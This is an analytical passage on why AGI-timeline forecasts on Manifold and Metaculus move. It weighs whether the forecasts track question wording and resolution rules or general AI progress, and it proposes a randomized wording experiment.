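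The evidence from Manifold is more mixed. The headline year of *AGI When?* went from 2032 to 2046 in about five months, while AI was improving. That makes little sense as a forecast of AGI in general, but more sense if traders were worried about how the market would resolve. Traders in the yearly "before 2027" market also discussed how strict the moderators would be. Prices in the active markets therefore seem to reflect the resolution rules, or at least traders' guesses about the resolver. The price of the inactive copy of the strong question probably reflects neither the wording nor the capability, since hardly anyone has traded on it.

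The evidence for Metaculus is the least conclusive. The weak question's date stayed about two years away for 18 months of rapid progress, which fits the wording hypothesis if forecasters were waiting for somebody to run old tests. But its sudden move in December 2024, and the strong question's in March 2026, look more like reactions to AI in general. The best guess is that most forecasters there start from a general view of AI progress and adjust it for what they know of the tests, and that this adjustment affects the level of the forecast more than its month-to-month movements.

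Metaculus could test this by giving randomly chosen users a version of the strong question without the robot test. AI Impacts' surveys have shown that small differences between questions can move AI researchers' dates by decades, so the experiment would also need a version that keeps all the tests but changes the title. If removing the robot test hardly changed the date but removing "general AI" from the title did, the general-idea hypothesis would be right about Metaculus after all.
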